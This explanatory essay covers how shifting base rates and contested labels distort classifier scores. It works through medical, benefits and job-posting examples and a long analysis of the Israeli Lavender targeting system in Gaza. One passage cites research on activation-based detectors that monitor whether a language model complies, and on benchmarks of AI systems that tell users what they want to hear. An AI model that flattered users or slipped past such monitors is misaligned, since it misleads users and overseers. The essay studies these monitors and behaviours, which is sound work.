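# Evaluating classifiers on contested categories when test and deployment base rates differ

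## How base rates and disputed labels change what a score means

A classifier is a procedure, learned from data or written as rules, that assigns cases to a category or gives each case a score. Hospitals use classifiers to flag possible sepsis, benefit agencies use them to flag possible fraud, and armies have used them to flag possible combatants. To test a classifier, an evaluator runs it on cases that already have an answer, called the reference label, and counts how often the classifier's output matches it. The reference label can come from anyone, however sure they were of the answer.

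The counts can mislead even when the arithmetic is correct. The category may be far rarer in the field than in the test data. Its base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases that belong to it, and some of the most quoted performance measures depend heavily on this rate. The labels may also be wrong, or may rest on a definition that informed people reject. The base-rate problem is the easier of the two because it has an exact solution under the right conditions.

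### One classifier, two base rates

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the cases that belong to a category and 10% of the cases that do not. The 90% is its sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall. The 10% is its false positive rate. Medical papers tend to report specificity instead, which is one minus the false positive rate and so is also 90% here. An evaluator tests the classifier on 1,000 cases, half of them members of the category. An agency then puts it to work on a population in which 2% are members. For 1,000 cases in each setting, the outcomes are these:

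| | Test: flagged | Test: not flagged | Field: flagged | Field: not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 450 | 50 | 18 | 2 |
| Non-members | 50 | 450 | 98 | 882 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 116 | 884 |

Each half of the table is a two-by-two grid, and nearly every measure of a classifier is a ratio of cells in that grid. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same in both halves because each is calculated within a single row, using only members or only non-members. Precision, the share of flagged cases that belong to the category, is calculated down a column, so it combines the two rows and depends on how big each one is. It is 450 out of 500, or 90%, in the test and 18 out of 116, about 15.5%, in the field. The classifier still tells members from non-members as well as it did in the test. Precision falls because the field has 49 non-members for every member, so the 10% of non-members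 flagged by mistake outnumber the 90% of members flagged correctly.

This is why "error rate" means little without a denominator. In the field half of the table, the classifier gets 10% of all cases wrong, misses 10% of members and flags 10% of non-members. But 84.5% of its flags are wrong (the false discovery rate), and this is the figure that matters to someone who has received a letter about suspected fraud. Only 0.2% of the cases it doesn't flag are members. A vendor could call any of these figures the error rate.

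"Accuracy", the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, has a different defect. It is 90% in both the test and the field, so it does not reflect the sharp fall in precision. A rule that never flags anyone would be more accurate in the field, at 98%. Meehl and Rosen (1955) made this point about psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. By their standard, a test is worth using only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. Flagging a group of cases raises accuracy only if more than half of them are members of the category. At a base rate of 2%, this requires sensitivity to be more than 49 times the false positive rate, but in this example it is only nine times that rate.

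The classifier may still be useful. Accuracy treats a missed member and a wrongly flagged non-member as equally bad, but people rarely see them that way, and the right threshold (the score at or above which a case is flagged) depends on how harmful each error is. Members make up 15.5% of the flagged group, nearly eight times their share of the population. Flagging may be worthwhile if it leads to a second look that takes little effort and does no harm.

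A recent medical imaging competition showed the same pattern as the invented numbers. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes RARE25, in which eleven teams built systems to spot early cancerous change in endoscopic images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. One team's system was 97.25% accurate on the images the team had held back for checking, but it found only 66% of the lesions. About 5% of the training images showed a lesion, so a system that never raised an alarm would have been about 95% accurate.

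The organisers ranked the teams by precision at the threshold that detected 90% of lesions. On the full test set, with 3,232 images of lesions and 23,176 without, the best system had a precision of 32%. When the organisers resampled the images to one lesion per hundred normal images, which they took to be the rate in routine surveillance, its precision was 3.5%, and no team got above 4%. The same system had an AUROC of 0.920 on the full set, meaning that a randomly chosen lesion image had a 92% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen normal image. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing classifiers but a poor guide to how many alarms will be false.

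### Correcting for a new base rate

The calculation from test to field is easier in odds than in probabilities. A probability p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, so 90% is 9 to 1. The prior odds, which are the odds that a case is a member before seeing the classifier's output, are 1 to 1 in the balanced test and 1 to 49 in the field. A flag multiplies those odds by sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 9 for this classifier. A flagged case therefore has odds of 9 to 1 of being a member in the test, or 90%, and 9 to 49 in the field, or 15.5% (9/58).

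It follows that an evaluator who has the test result and both base rates does not need to rerun anything:

odds in the field = odds in the test × (field prior odds ÷ test prior odds)

Multiplying the test odds of 9 by 1/49 again gives 9 to 49. The RARE25 figures allow a check on real images. Precision was 32%, or odds of 0.47, when the prior odds were 3,232 to 23,176. For prior odds of 1 to 100, the formula predicts precision of about 3.3%, close to the 3.5% that Jaspers and colleagues measured.

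Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, give the same correction for individual scores. If a classifier's scores are calibrated on balanced data, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 15.5% probability of membership in a population with a base rate of 2%, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to 2%. A case would need a score above 0.98 to be more likely than not a member. The correction adds one constant to the log-odds, about −3.9 in this example. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a practical way to find the constant. The auditor labels a small pilot sample from the field and picks the constant that makes the average corrected score equal the share of members in the pilot. This requires true outcomes, so if they take two years to appear, the auditor must wait that long to make the correction.

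All of this assumes label shift, which means that the base rate changes but members and non-members each look the same as before. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, illustrate it with a bank that sorts incoming messages. Normally one message in ten is a complaint, and after an outage four in ten are. If more people complain but use the same words as before, that is label shift. If they now complain about the outage, in words the classifier has seldom encountered, more than the base rate has changed and the formula no longer holds. In RARE25 label shift held by construction, because the organisers drew both samples from the same pool of images. The close match is therefore a check on the algebra and is little evidence of what would happen in a new hospital.

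### When the correction fails

The formula requires the field base rate, which is often unknown but can be estimated from unlabelled field data. The evaluator corrects the scores using a guessed base rate, takes the average of the corrected scores as a new guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This works well if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of cases scored 0.7 are members of the category, but is not guaranteed to work otherwise. Iqbal and colleagues tried it on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over options the user defines. Across simulated changes of base rate, the correction cut the gap between stated confidence and actual success by 2.7 percentage points on a financial news dataset and by 1.8 on a hate speech dataset, the two where Jev was initially worst calibrated. On the other three datasets, the effect was not statistically significant.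 Recalibrating on labelled examples helped far more.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate can also change with the base rate. Each is calculated from only one row of the table, so a change in the base rate alone should not affect them, but the things that make a category common in one place and rare in another also tend to change the mix of easy and hard cases. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a disease as a continuous trait with a cut-off above which doctors call a patient ill. In a specialist clinic, many patients are far above the cut-off, where a test detects them easily. The healthy patients there have often come because something looked wrong, so they are just below the cut-off and more likely to get false positives. When the general public is screened, those who are ill are more often borderline, and most healthy people are far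 below the cut-off. In the model, moving from clinic to public lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, in some scenarios by as much as 30%.

In studies of real diagnostic tests, sensitivity and specificity often vary with prevalence. Across 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies, sensitivity or specificity differed by 0 to 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence within a meta-analysis, and the relationship was statistically significant in eight of the 23. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. A later analysis of 6,909 studies found the same for specificity, but also found that sensitivity rose with prevalence. These are associations, and prevalence is probably a proxy for the mix of patients and for differences in how the studies recruited and checked them.

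Correcting precision for a new base rate can give a figure that is far off if error rates also change with prevalence. In studies of spiral CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, prevalence ranged from 25% to 82%. A positive scan multiplied the odds of a clot by about 25 at the low end and by only 2.35 at the high end. Someone who corrected the high-prevalence result to a prevalence of 25% would predict precision of about 44%, but the figure that fits the low-prevalence studies is about 89%. The prediction is too low because the false positive rate fell along with the prevalence.

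A threshold set on one kind of data can produce far more false positives on another. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) examines detectors that use a language model's internal activations to judge whether it is complying with a request. Researchers set a threshold to give a 5% false positive rate in one subject area, then applied it in others. The median false positive rate elsewhere was a tolerable 7%, but in the worst twentieth of cases it was 26% or more. At a base rate of 2% and sensitivity of 90%, a rise in the false positive rate from 5% to 26% would cut precision from 27% to under 7%. The detectors still ranked cases nearly as well as before, so the problem was the threshold.

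An obvious repair, then, is to label a few cases from the field and reset the threshold. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, tried this with five image-recognition networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They trained each network on one public collection of images and tested it on others. On the other collections, average sensitivity fell from 83% to 73% and specificity from 87% to 51%. They then used 10% of the new images (between 48 and 70) to choose a new threshold. Specificity rose to 67%, but sensitivity dropped to 61%, so the average of the two rose only from 61.6% to 63.9%. In a population where 2% have the disease, precision would rise from about 3% to a little under 4%.

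The reason is that the networks had become worse at ranking. Their AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.702, and moving a threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other without improving the ranking. When a classifier still ranks well, a few labels help much more. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests the same commercial model as a detector of misbehaviour by AI systems, found that ten labelled items closed most of the gap between the default threshold and the best possible one.

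Even there, the gains need to be checked against the base rate, as Meehl and Rosen argued. One of the benchmarks, on whether AI systems tell users what they want to hear, had 123 positive cases and 27 negative ones. Fitting the threshold raised the detector's F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, from 0.640 to 0.901, which is the same score it would get by flagging every case.

### Three troubles with reference labels

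In the examples so far, we have treated the labels as true. That is a fair approximation for a retinal disease, but often not for "combatant" or "harmful". Labels can be unreliable for different reasons, which need separate remedies.

Sometimes the facts of a case are unknown. Investigators may never learn whether a man killed in an air strike belonged to an armed group, and a benefits agency may never examine a fraudulent claim. In many fields, labels exist only for the cases that someone chose to investigate, a problem known as selective labels. More evidence would settle these cases, but without it the evaluator can only give a range for the classifier's performance, by counting the unknown cases first one way and then the other.

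Sometimes a label is wrong about a fact that can be checked. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a language model to sort 35,618 LinkedIn job postings into remote and not remote, and compared its answers with the box that employers tick. The model classified about 300 postings as remote that employers had not marked as remote. Farahat audited these postings and found that 86% were remote according to their own text, so the employers' labels were wrong in those cases. Scoring the model against the employers' labels therefore made a very precise classifier look less precise than it was.

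A contested category here means one whose boundary informed people dispute even when they agree on the facts of a case. Two officers may agree that a man drives supplies for a militia but disagree about whether that makes him a combatant. Two moderators may read the same joke, know who told it and to whom, and still disagree about whether it is hateful.

A careful second reader can correct labelling errors but can't settle a disputed boundary. A majority vote among five labellers also averages out slips of attention, but on a disputed boundary it only records which view was more common among those five, and five others might well have voted differently. Error and dispute can look alike in the data, since both appear as two labellers giving different answers. One way to distinguish them is to have labellers record the facts separately from their verdict. If two labellers recorded different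 facts, at least one probably made a mistake or lacked evidence. If they recorded the same facts but reached different verdicts, rereading the file will not resolve the disagreement.

### Contested concepts and what a label measures

The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the classic account of disputes that continue after people agree on the facts. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he compared two claims about a picture. If someone says it is painted in oils and someone else says tempera, both know what would settle the matter. If someone says it is a work of art, the other may object because they hold a different view of what art is. Gallie held that for some concepts, including art and democracy, disputes of the second kind never end, but are not mere confusion because respectable arguments support each side.

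Gallie sets fairly strict conditions for such a concept. People must use it to credit a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts that people can reasonably rank differently by importance, and it must be open to revision as circumstances change. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the concept and have some grasp of their reasons. Gallie illustrates this with an imaginary bowling championship that has no points and goes to whichever team plays best. One team's supporters value speed most, another's value direction or spin, and each group sincerely calls its own team the champions.

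The labels "harmful", "fraudulent" and "combatant" don't describe achievements, so they fit Gallie's definition only loosely, but they have the same structure. People who judge whether a message is harmful consider the speaker's intent, the likelihood of injury, its severity and who would suffer it, and they can agree on all four but weigh them differently.

Gallie also considered the objection that the parties to a dispute may be using one word for two different concepts, and that using two words would end the dispute. He replied that they are contesting a single concept if their uses all descend from a common exemplar whose authority they all accept, as every team in the championship is trying to play the same original game. Without such an exemplar, the objection seems right, and the evaluator's job is easier. If a benefit office uses "fraud" for any overpayment that a claimant could have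 prevented and a criminal court uses it for deliberate deception, the evaluator can use two labels and score the classifier on both.

Social scientists approach the same difficulty through measurement. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) point out that many things computer systems are supposed to predict, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, are constructs. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so developers infer it from something observable. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurements capture the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree and needs several lines of argument to support it.

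Jacobs and Wallach's best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrest is a measurable but imperfect proxy for crime, since police arrest some innocent people and many crimes lead to no arrest. Testing COMPAS against another tool built on arrests would not reveal this problem, because the two would agree, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives a false sense of security. In their second example, from American health care, systems meant to find the patients with the greatest needs predicted the greatest costs instead. Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black.

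A bad proxy is a different problem from a contested boundary. Arrests would be a poor measure of crime even if everyone agreed on what a crime was. Some traditions in the social sciences hold that no measurement of a contested construct can be valid until people agree on one understanding of it. Jacobs and Wallach would let a developer go ahead without agreement, provided the developer says which understanding the system measures. That seems the only workable rule for categories like "harmful", where waiting for agreement would mean never evaluating anything. However, people who reject the stated definition can then legitimately reject the score as well. Jacobs and Wallach regard this as a gain, because it brings a dispute about values into the open instead of leaving it hidden in the mathematics.

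The choice of definition can change a score substantially. Suppose a classifier flags 100 people, of whom 90 meet a broad definition of the category and 60 meet a narrow one. Its precision is 90% under the broad definition and 60% under the narrow one. Each figure is correct for its definition, and studying the 100 people further would not show which definition is right.

The choice of definition affects sensitivity and the base rate as well as precision. Suppose the 100 flagged people come from a population of 10,000, in which 300 meet the broad definition and 100 meet the narrow one. The classifier has found 90 of the 300 people who meet the broad definition, a sensitivity of 30%, and 60 of the 100 who meet the narrow one, a sensitivity of 60%. The broad definition therefore gives higher precision (90% rather than 60%) but lower sensitivity, so advocates on either side can cite a favorable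 figure. Moving from the broad definition to the narrow one also lowers the base rate from 3% to 1%, although the population is the same.

### How the two problems compound

A disagreement about labels is usually also a disagreement about the base rate, so the prior-odds correction can go badly wrong. The formula combines a test result with a field base rate. If the test labels follow a broad definition and the base-rate estimate comes from an agency that uses a narrow one, the output doesn't match either definition.

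Plain labelling errors also distort scores far more when the category is rare. In the field population of 1,000 cases with 20 true members, a perfect classifier flags exactly those 20. If labellers wrongly mark 5% of the 980 non-members as members, they add 49 false members, and the classifier appears to have found only 20 of 69, a sensitivity of 29%. In the balanced test, with 500 members and 500 non-members, the same error rate adds 25 false members, and the classifier appears to have found 500 of 525, or 95%. An evaluator who saw both results might conclude that the classifier performed much worse in the field, when only the base rate had changed.

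For an imperfect classifier even the direction of the distortion depends on something evaluators seldom measure, which is whether the labellers and the classifier make the same mistakes. Take the original classifier, with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate, and the same 49 wrong labels:

| Field population, 1,000 cases | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 90% | 15.5% |
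| 49 wrong labels, unrelated to the classifier's errors | 33% | 20% |
| 49 wrong labels, all on cases the classifier wrongly flagged | 97% | 58% |

In the last row, the labellers make the same errors as the classifier for the same reason, perhaps an alarming word used innocently or a surname shared with a suspect, so the classifier appears to perform very well. The risk is greatest when labellers see the classifier's output before choosing their own label, or when the classifier was trained on labels from the same people, and both are common.

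The wrong labels also inflate the apparent base rate from 2% to 6.9%. An evaluator who used that figure to apply the prior-odds correction to the balanced test result would forecast a precision of 40% in deployment, when the true precision is 15.5%. An evaluator who knows the labellers' error rates can remove most of this inflation, but for a contested category it is unclear what counts as a labelling error.

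Rarity also makes it harder to solve the problem by checking more labels. The usual check is to read a sample of the flagged cases and count how many are right. In Farahat's job postings, this check would have found the language model highly precise. But the model had missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid better than the ones it caught, so an estimate of the pay gap between remote and other jobs came out nearly 40% too low. Finding misses requires reading unflagged cases, where they are rare. In the field half of the worked example, 2 of the 884 unflagged cases are members, so an auditor drawing files at random would read about 440 for every miss. If that auditor wrongly marks 5% of non-members as members, the same 440 files will also yield about 22 correctly unflagged cases that look like misses.

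## Lavender: a sample check of who counts as a militant

In the autumn of 2023 the Israeli army reportedly checked a few hundred flagged names by hand and, because the result looked good, let officers act on tens of thousands more. Abraham (2024) reported this in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham about a system they had used in the Gaza war that followed the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023.

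According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents to give almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100. The score was an estimate of how likely the person was to be active in the armed wing of Hamas, which governed Gaza, or in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior militants.

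At first the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found 90% of the selections correct. The army then approved Lavender for general use. Officers no longer had to look at the underlying intelligence or ask why someone had scored highly. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the army assumed that the armed groups included no women.

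### What the Israeli military denies

The Israel Defense Forces reject this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence. Under IDF rules, a human analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a person's presence in the database can't be the only ground for an attack. In a reply to The Guardian, the IDF also denied using any artificial intelligence system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

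That last denial is hard to reconcile with other evidence. According to the Jerusalem Post, three people familiar with the Israeli systems told the Washington Post that Lavender scored each person's likelihood of being a member. Human Rights Watch describes a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, about a machine-learning tool for "finding new terrorists". The army first used the tool in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or a closely related system.

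Other parts of the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF mostly describes its rules while the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The sample check, the 90% and the 20 seconds are known only from unnamed officers, and the IDF's two statements neither confirm nor dispute the 90%. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the army used the tools. The officers also disagree about timing. One told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would put its end at about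 the time the army approved Lavender for general use. Another said that everyone Lavender had marked went into a tracking system some weeks later. So nobody outside the army knows how many of the 37,000 names led to a strike. But the officers described the check in enough detail to work out what it could have shown.

### What a sample of flagged names can measure

The check estimated Lavender's precision, and several hundred names are enough to do that fairly well. If the sample had 300 names and 90% were correct, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, so the true figure would probably lie between 86.6% and 93.4%. On a list of 37,000 people, that would mean between 2,400 and 5,000 were wrongly marked, with a central estimate of 3,700.

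Those 3,700 people are 10% of the list but only about 0.16% of the Gazans who were not militants, because the population is so large. If the false positive rate had been 1%, which still sounds low, the system would have wrongly marked nearly 23,000 people.

The sample contained only people whom the system had flagged, so it held no information about militants whom the system had missed. The IDF says that Hamas has "tens of thousands of militants", which is too vague to fill the gap. Two guesses within that range give very different results:

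| | If Gaza had 40,000 militants | If Gaza had 60,000 militants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Correctly flagged | 33,300 | 33,300 |
| Missed | 6,700 | 26,700 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 56% |
| Wrongly flagged | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| False positive rate | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |

A sample of flagged names would look the same in both columns. Sampling unflagged names would help little, since even in the first column only about one in 340 of them is a militant. It would take less work to leave some known militants out of the training data and count how many of them the system flags. This would probably overstate the system's sensitivity, since the militants an army already knows about are likely to be easier to find than the rest.

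The table also shows that, with 40,000 militants in a population of 2.33 million, a flag must multiply the odds of membership by about 500 to reach 90% precision. The flag in the previous section's invented example multiplied them by nine. Phone records and lists of associates might support such a sharp distinction, especially with a strict threshold. But the sample would also have come out at 90% if only 70% of the names were right and lenient checkers accepted two-thirds of the wrong ones.

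### Lower thresholds and a changing population

The 90% applied to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. According to B., the army lowered the threshold to attack people with lower scores on days when it ran short of targets, and the size of the list "changed all the time". Multiplying 37,000 by 10% therefore assumes that the list was as precise at its longest as it was when the staff checked it, which is unlikely.

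Lowering the threshold adds people whom the system rates as less likely to be militants than those already on the list. Suppose the staff had sampled a list of 20,000 people, 18,000 of them correctly marked, and the army then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 more, of whom 60% were militants. Precision over the whole list of 37,000 would fall to 76%, and the number of people wrongly marked would rise from 2,000 to 8,800. Applying the original check's 90% precision to the longer list would give an estimate of only 3,700 people wrongly marked.

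Lowering the threshold finds more militants but also wrongly flags more people. *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) describes the same tradeoff in facial recognition. The army would have needed both error rates at each threshold to know what it was giving up, but the reported check gave only the precision at one threshold.

The population was also changing. The Washington Post's sources said that frequent changes of address or phone number could raise a person's score. In peacetime, this may be a sign that someone is avoiding surveillance. After the bombing began, civilians fled their homes, lost their phones or lent them to relatives, so more people who had nothing to do with Hamas would have shown the same signs. This breaks the label-shift assumption that non-members look the same as before. Scores computed from fresh data would have become less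 reliable, and a sample taken in the second week of the war could not have shown by how much.

The number of people wrongly marked also depends on the length of the list. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion piece in +972 Magazine, argues that more accurate strikes can lead to more killing overall by making a larger campaign possible. This is arithmetically possible, since a list of 10,000 names with 10% wrong contains 1,000 mistakes, while a list of 40,000 with 5% wrong contains 2,000. None of these figures includes bystanders. Two officers interviewed by Abraham said that the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so a strike on a correctly marked man could kill more civilians than a strike on a wrongly marked one who was alone.

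### Affiliation, membership and fighting

All of this takes the checkers' verdicts as given, but it is unclear what they were judging. Abraham reports 90% accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas" but later concludes that the other 10% were not members of its military wing, which is a different finding. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, so a police officer or a clerk could be affiliated with it without belonging to the armed wing. If the checkers counted such people as correct identifications, fewer than 90% of the names belonged to fighters. Abraham may only have been using "affiliation" loosely. The checkers' instructions would settle the matter, but they are not public.

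The officers' remarks suggest that the definition of a Hamas operative changed. One asked whether the term covers someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who has left. B. said that the army sometimes defined an operative more broadly, and the system then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. He attributed changes in the list's length to "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is", which conflates the threshold for flagging someone with the definition of an operative. Lowering the threshold flags more people without changing the definition. Broadening the definition changes which flags count as correct, so it can raise measured precision without reducing the number of civilians flagged.

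The definition also affects what the system learns. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their legal and technical study of Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) say that the system uses positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch draws the same conclusion from the 2023 presentation. The method starts with a set of people whom the army regards as militants and a much larger set whom it has not classified. An algorithm looks for characteristics that are common in the first set and unusual in the second, then scores everyone by how closely they resemble the first set. The method can be used without a list of confirmed civilians, but errors in the first set carry over directly into the scores.

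One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the first set included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, some of them civil defence workers. If a rescue worker's pattern of calls counts as a militant's, other people with similar patterns will score higher, including some who don't work for Hamas. A check might not expose this, because the checkers were army intelligence staff and presumably used the army's own definition. They would then have marked the identification of a rescue worker as correct for the same reason that the system flagged him. As the previous section showed, a classifier looks much better than it is when its errors coincide with its labellers'.

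The checkers also knew, or could easily have guessed, that the system had flagged every name they checked. Mixing in unflagged residents without identifying them would have shown how readily the checkers found "affiliation" in anyone's file. If they had found it in 5% of ordinary residents, when at most 2% or 3% were militants, their verdicts on the flagged names would deserve less trust.

### Who may lawfully be attacked

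Even careful checkers with complete files would have needed a rule for who counts as a militant, and lawyers disagree about what it should be. The IDF holds that a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or directly participates in hostilities. On this view a member can be attacked at any time, as a soldier can, whatever his job. This published definition is broad, but if the checkers took "affiliation with Hamas" literally, they were applying an even looser one.

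In 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance proposing a stricter test, under which people can be targeted as members of a non-state armed group only if they have a continuous combat function. This means that their lasting role is to take a direct part in fighting, which includes preparing or commanding it. Recruiters, financiers and cooks without such a role remain civilians. The main argument for the test is that irregular groups have many loose supporters and no uniforms or enlistment papers, so a person's function is the best evidence of whether they are a member or a civilian. Critics object that the test favours irregular forces, because an enemy may attack an army's cook but not a militia's.

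On the narrowest reading, everyone outside a state's armed forces is a civilian, and civilians lose their protection only while they directly participate in hostilities. The ICRC accepts this rule for people who fight only occasionally. The ICRC would count someone who drives ammunition to a firing position as participating directly, but not someone who moves it from a factory to a distant depot.

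| May the person be attacked? | Membership of the armed wing | Continuous combat function | Direct participation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed-wing fighter asleep at home | Yes | Yes | No |
| Armed-wing bookkeeper | Yes | No | No |
| Civilian taking ammunition to a firing position | During the trip | During the trip | During the trip |
| Civil defence worker with no part in the fighting | No | No | No |

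Suppose that of 300 sampled people, 270 had some affiliation with Hamas, 225 belonged to its armed wing and 180 had a combat function. The same sample would give a precision of 90%, 75% or 60%, depending on which rule defines a militant. The narrowest rule, which counts only people taking part in hostilities at the time, gives no figure, because a score attached to a name can't capture what a person is doing at a particular moment. The officers said that the army usually struck these men at home, often at night, when few of them would have been taking part in hostilities.

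Human Rights Watch points out that when there is doubt, the laws of war presume a person is a civilian, but a scoring system has to place every resident somewhere on a scale of suspicion. To respect that presumption, an evaluator would count an undecided file as an error. Nobody has reported how the checkers dealt with such files. If 15 of 300 files were undecided, the choice of how to count them would change the result by five percentage points.

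### Where errors enter

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates these problems by dividing targeting into stages. He uses Lavender as an illustration without accepting that the army used it as reported. Legal qualification determines which class of people may be attacked. Classification determines whether a particular person belongs to that class, using a method and features chosen beforehand. Identification and location then establish that the person at a given place is the one on the list. Each stage can endanger a civilian, and Wolf argues that the duty to verify targets covers every stage.

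The reported sample check covered only classification. If the army had wrongly decided that civil defence workers were lawful targets, checkers who applied that decision would have marked them as correctly classified. The check also would not have caught the army later following the wrong man home, because it would already have recorded the name as a success.

Wolf distinguishes legally determinative features, which make a person a lawful target, from proxy features, which only tend to accompany them. Carrying munitions for an armed group is legally determinative. Even a uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets as members of an enemy force whatever they wear, but in a conventional war between states it is close to perfect. Hamas fighters often don't wear uniforms, so a system has to combine many weak proxies, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

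Wolf calls the combination a composite proxy feature. In his example of ten weak features, 90% of the people who show all ten are targets, but only 75% or 80% of those who show nine. One feature can also count heavily against membership, so if someone shows the nine incriminating features but is female, the probability might drop to 0.1%. None of these features makes anyone a lawful target. The percentages also hold only for a population with a similar base rate. If the army applied the ten features to a district with half as many militants per civilian, the 90% would fall to about 82%.

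Wolf's first recommended precaution is to establish the rate of false positives, because an army can't otherwise judge whether a method is indiscriminate or how many civilians an improvement would protect. He defines this as the rate at which non-targets are wrongly classified as targets, which is the definition used here, but his examples give the share of flagged people who are not targets. He describes a system in which "two out of ten potential targets classified are false positives", and he treats a 99% probability that a flagged person is a target as a false positive rate of 1 in 100.

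With Lavender's reported numbers, one mistake per 100 people flagged is 370 people on a list of 37,000, while one mistake per 100 non-targets is about 22,900 people. Wolf argues that halving the rate brings a much smaller humanitarian benefit when the rate is already as low as 1 in 100, so the military disadvantage may outweigh that benefit. Halving it would spare about 185 people from being wrongly marked under the first meaning and more than 11,000 under the second. A commander who adopted the definition and then reasoned from the examples could reject a precaution because they underestimated its benefit about sixtyfold.

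### Phones, relatives and the 20-second review

Some errors arise even after Lavender has identified the right person. The officers said that another program, Where's Daddy?, followed marked people and alerted the army when they entered their homes. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that does this by tracking mobile phones, and warns that a phone is an unreliable proxy for a person, especially in war. According to B., targets often gave their phones to a son, an older brother or some other man, whom the army then bombed in his house with his family. He said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of this kind.

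In Wolf's terms this can be a failure of identification. The army may have an accurate file on a militant and still strike whoever has his phone. A phone can also cause a classification error, since Lavender sometimes flagged people who had acquired an operative's old device. Checking names against files could catch the classification error but not the failure of identification. If 90% of the names were right and the tracked phone was with the right person 90% of the time, only 81% of strikes would be aimed at an actual militant.

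The brief human review would have caught few of these mistakes. Wolf treats a check of the target's sex as an extra feature that a human applies after the system proposes a target, and its value depends on how many of the system's errors it can detect. If half of the wrongly marked people were women, removing them would raise precision from 90% to nearly 95%. But the errors that the officers described mostly involved men (policemen, fighters' brothers, men with the same name as a militant), and confirming that the target was male would not have caught those.

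Officers kept the review short to save time. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours. At an hour each, a hundred analysts working eight hours a day would need more than six weeks. Those who defended the practice told Abraham there was no time to investigate every junior militant, and B. trusted the system more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right, and Wolf sees no inherent reason such systems should make more mistakes than people do. But none of the officers gave an error rate for the older manual procedure on similar cases. Without that human baseline, we can't tell from the reported 10% whether Lavender made targeting better or worse.

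The share of flagged names that analysts rejected would help to decide between the officers' account and the IDF's. If one name in ten was wrong and analysts examined each case independently, as the IDF says its rules require, they should have rejected about a tenth of the list. If they checked only for a male voice, they would have rejected few names other than those of women. The IDF has not published this figure in its statements on Lavender.

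The army could have further checked the system by investigating whom its strikes had killed and using the findings to correct the system. RUSI found no indication that it did, and relays a claim from Abraham's investigation that the army stopped carrying out damage assessments for strikes on junior militants.

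## Casualty records from Somalia and Gaza as evidence of targeting accuracy

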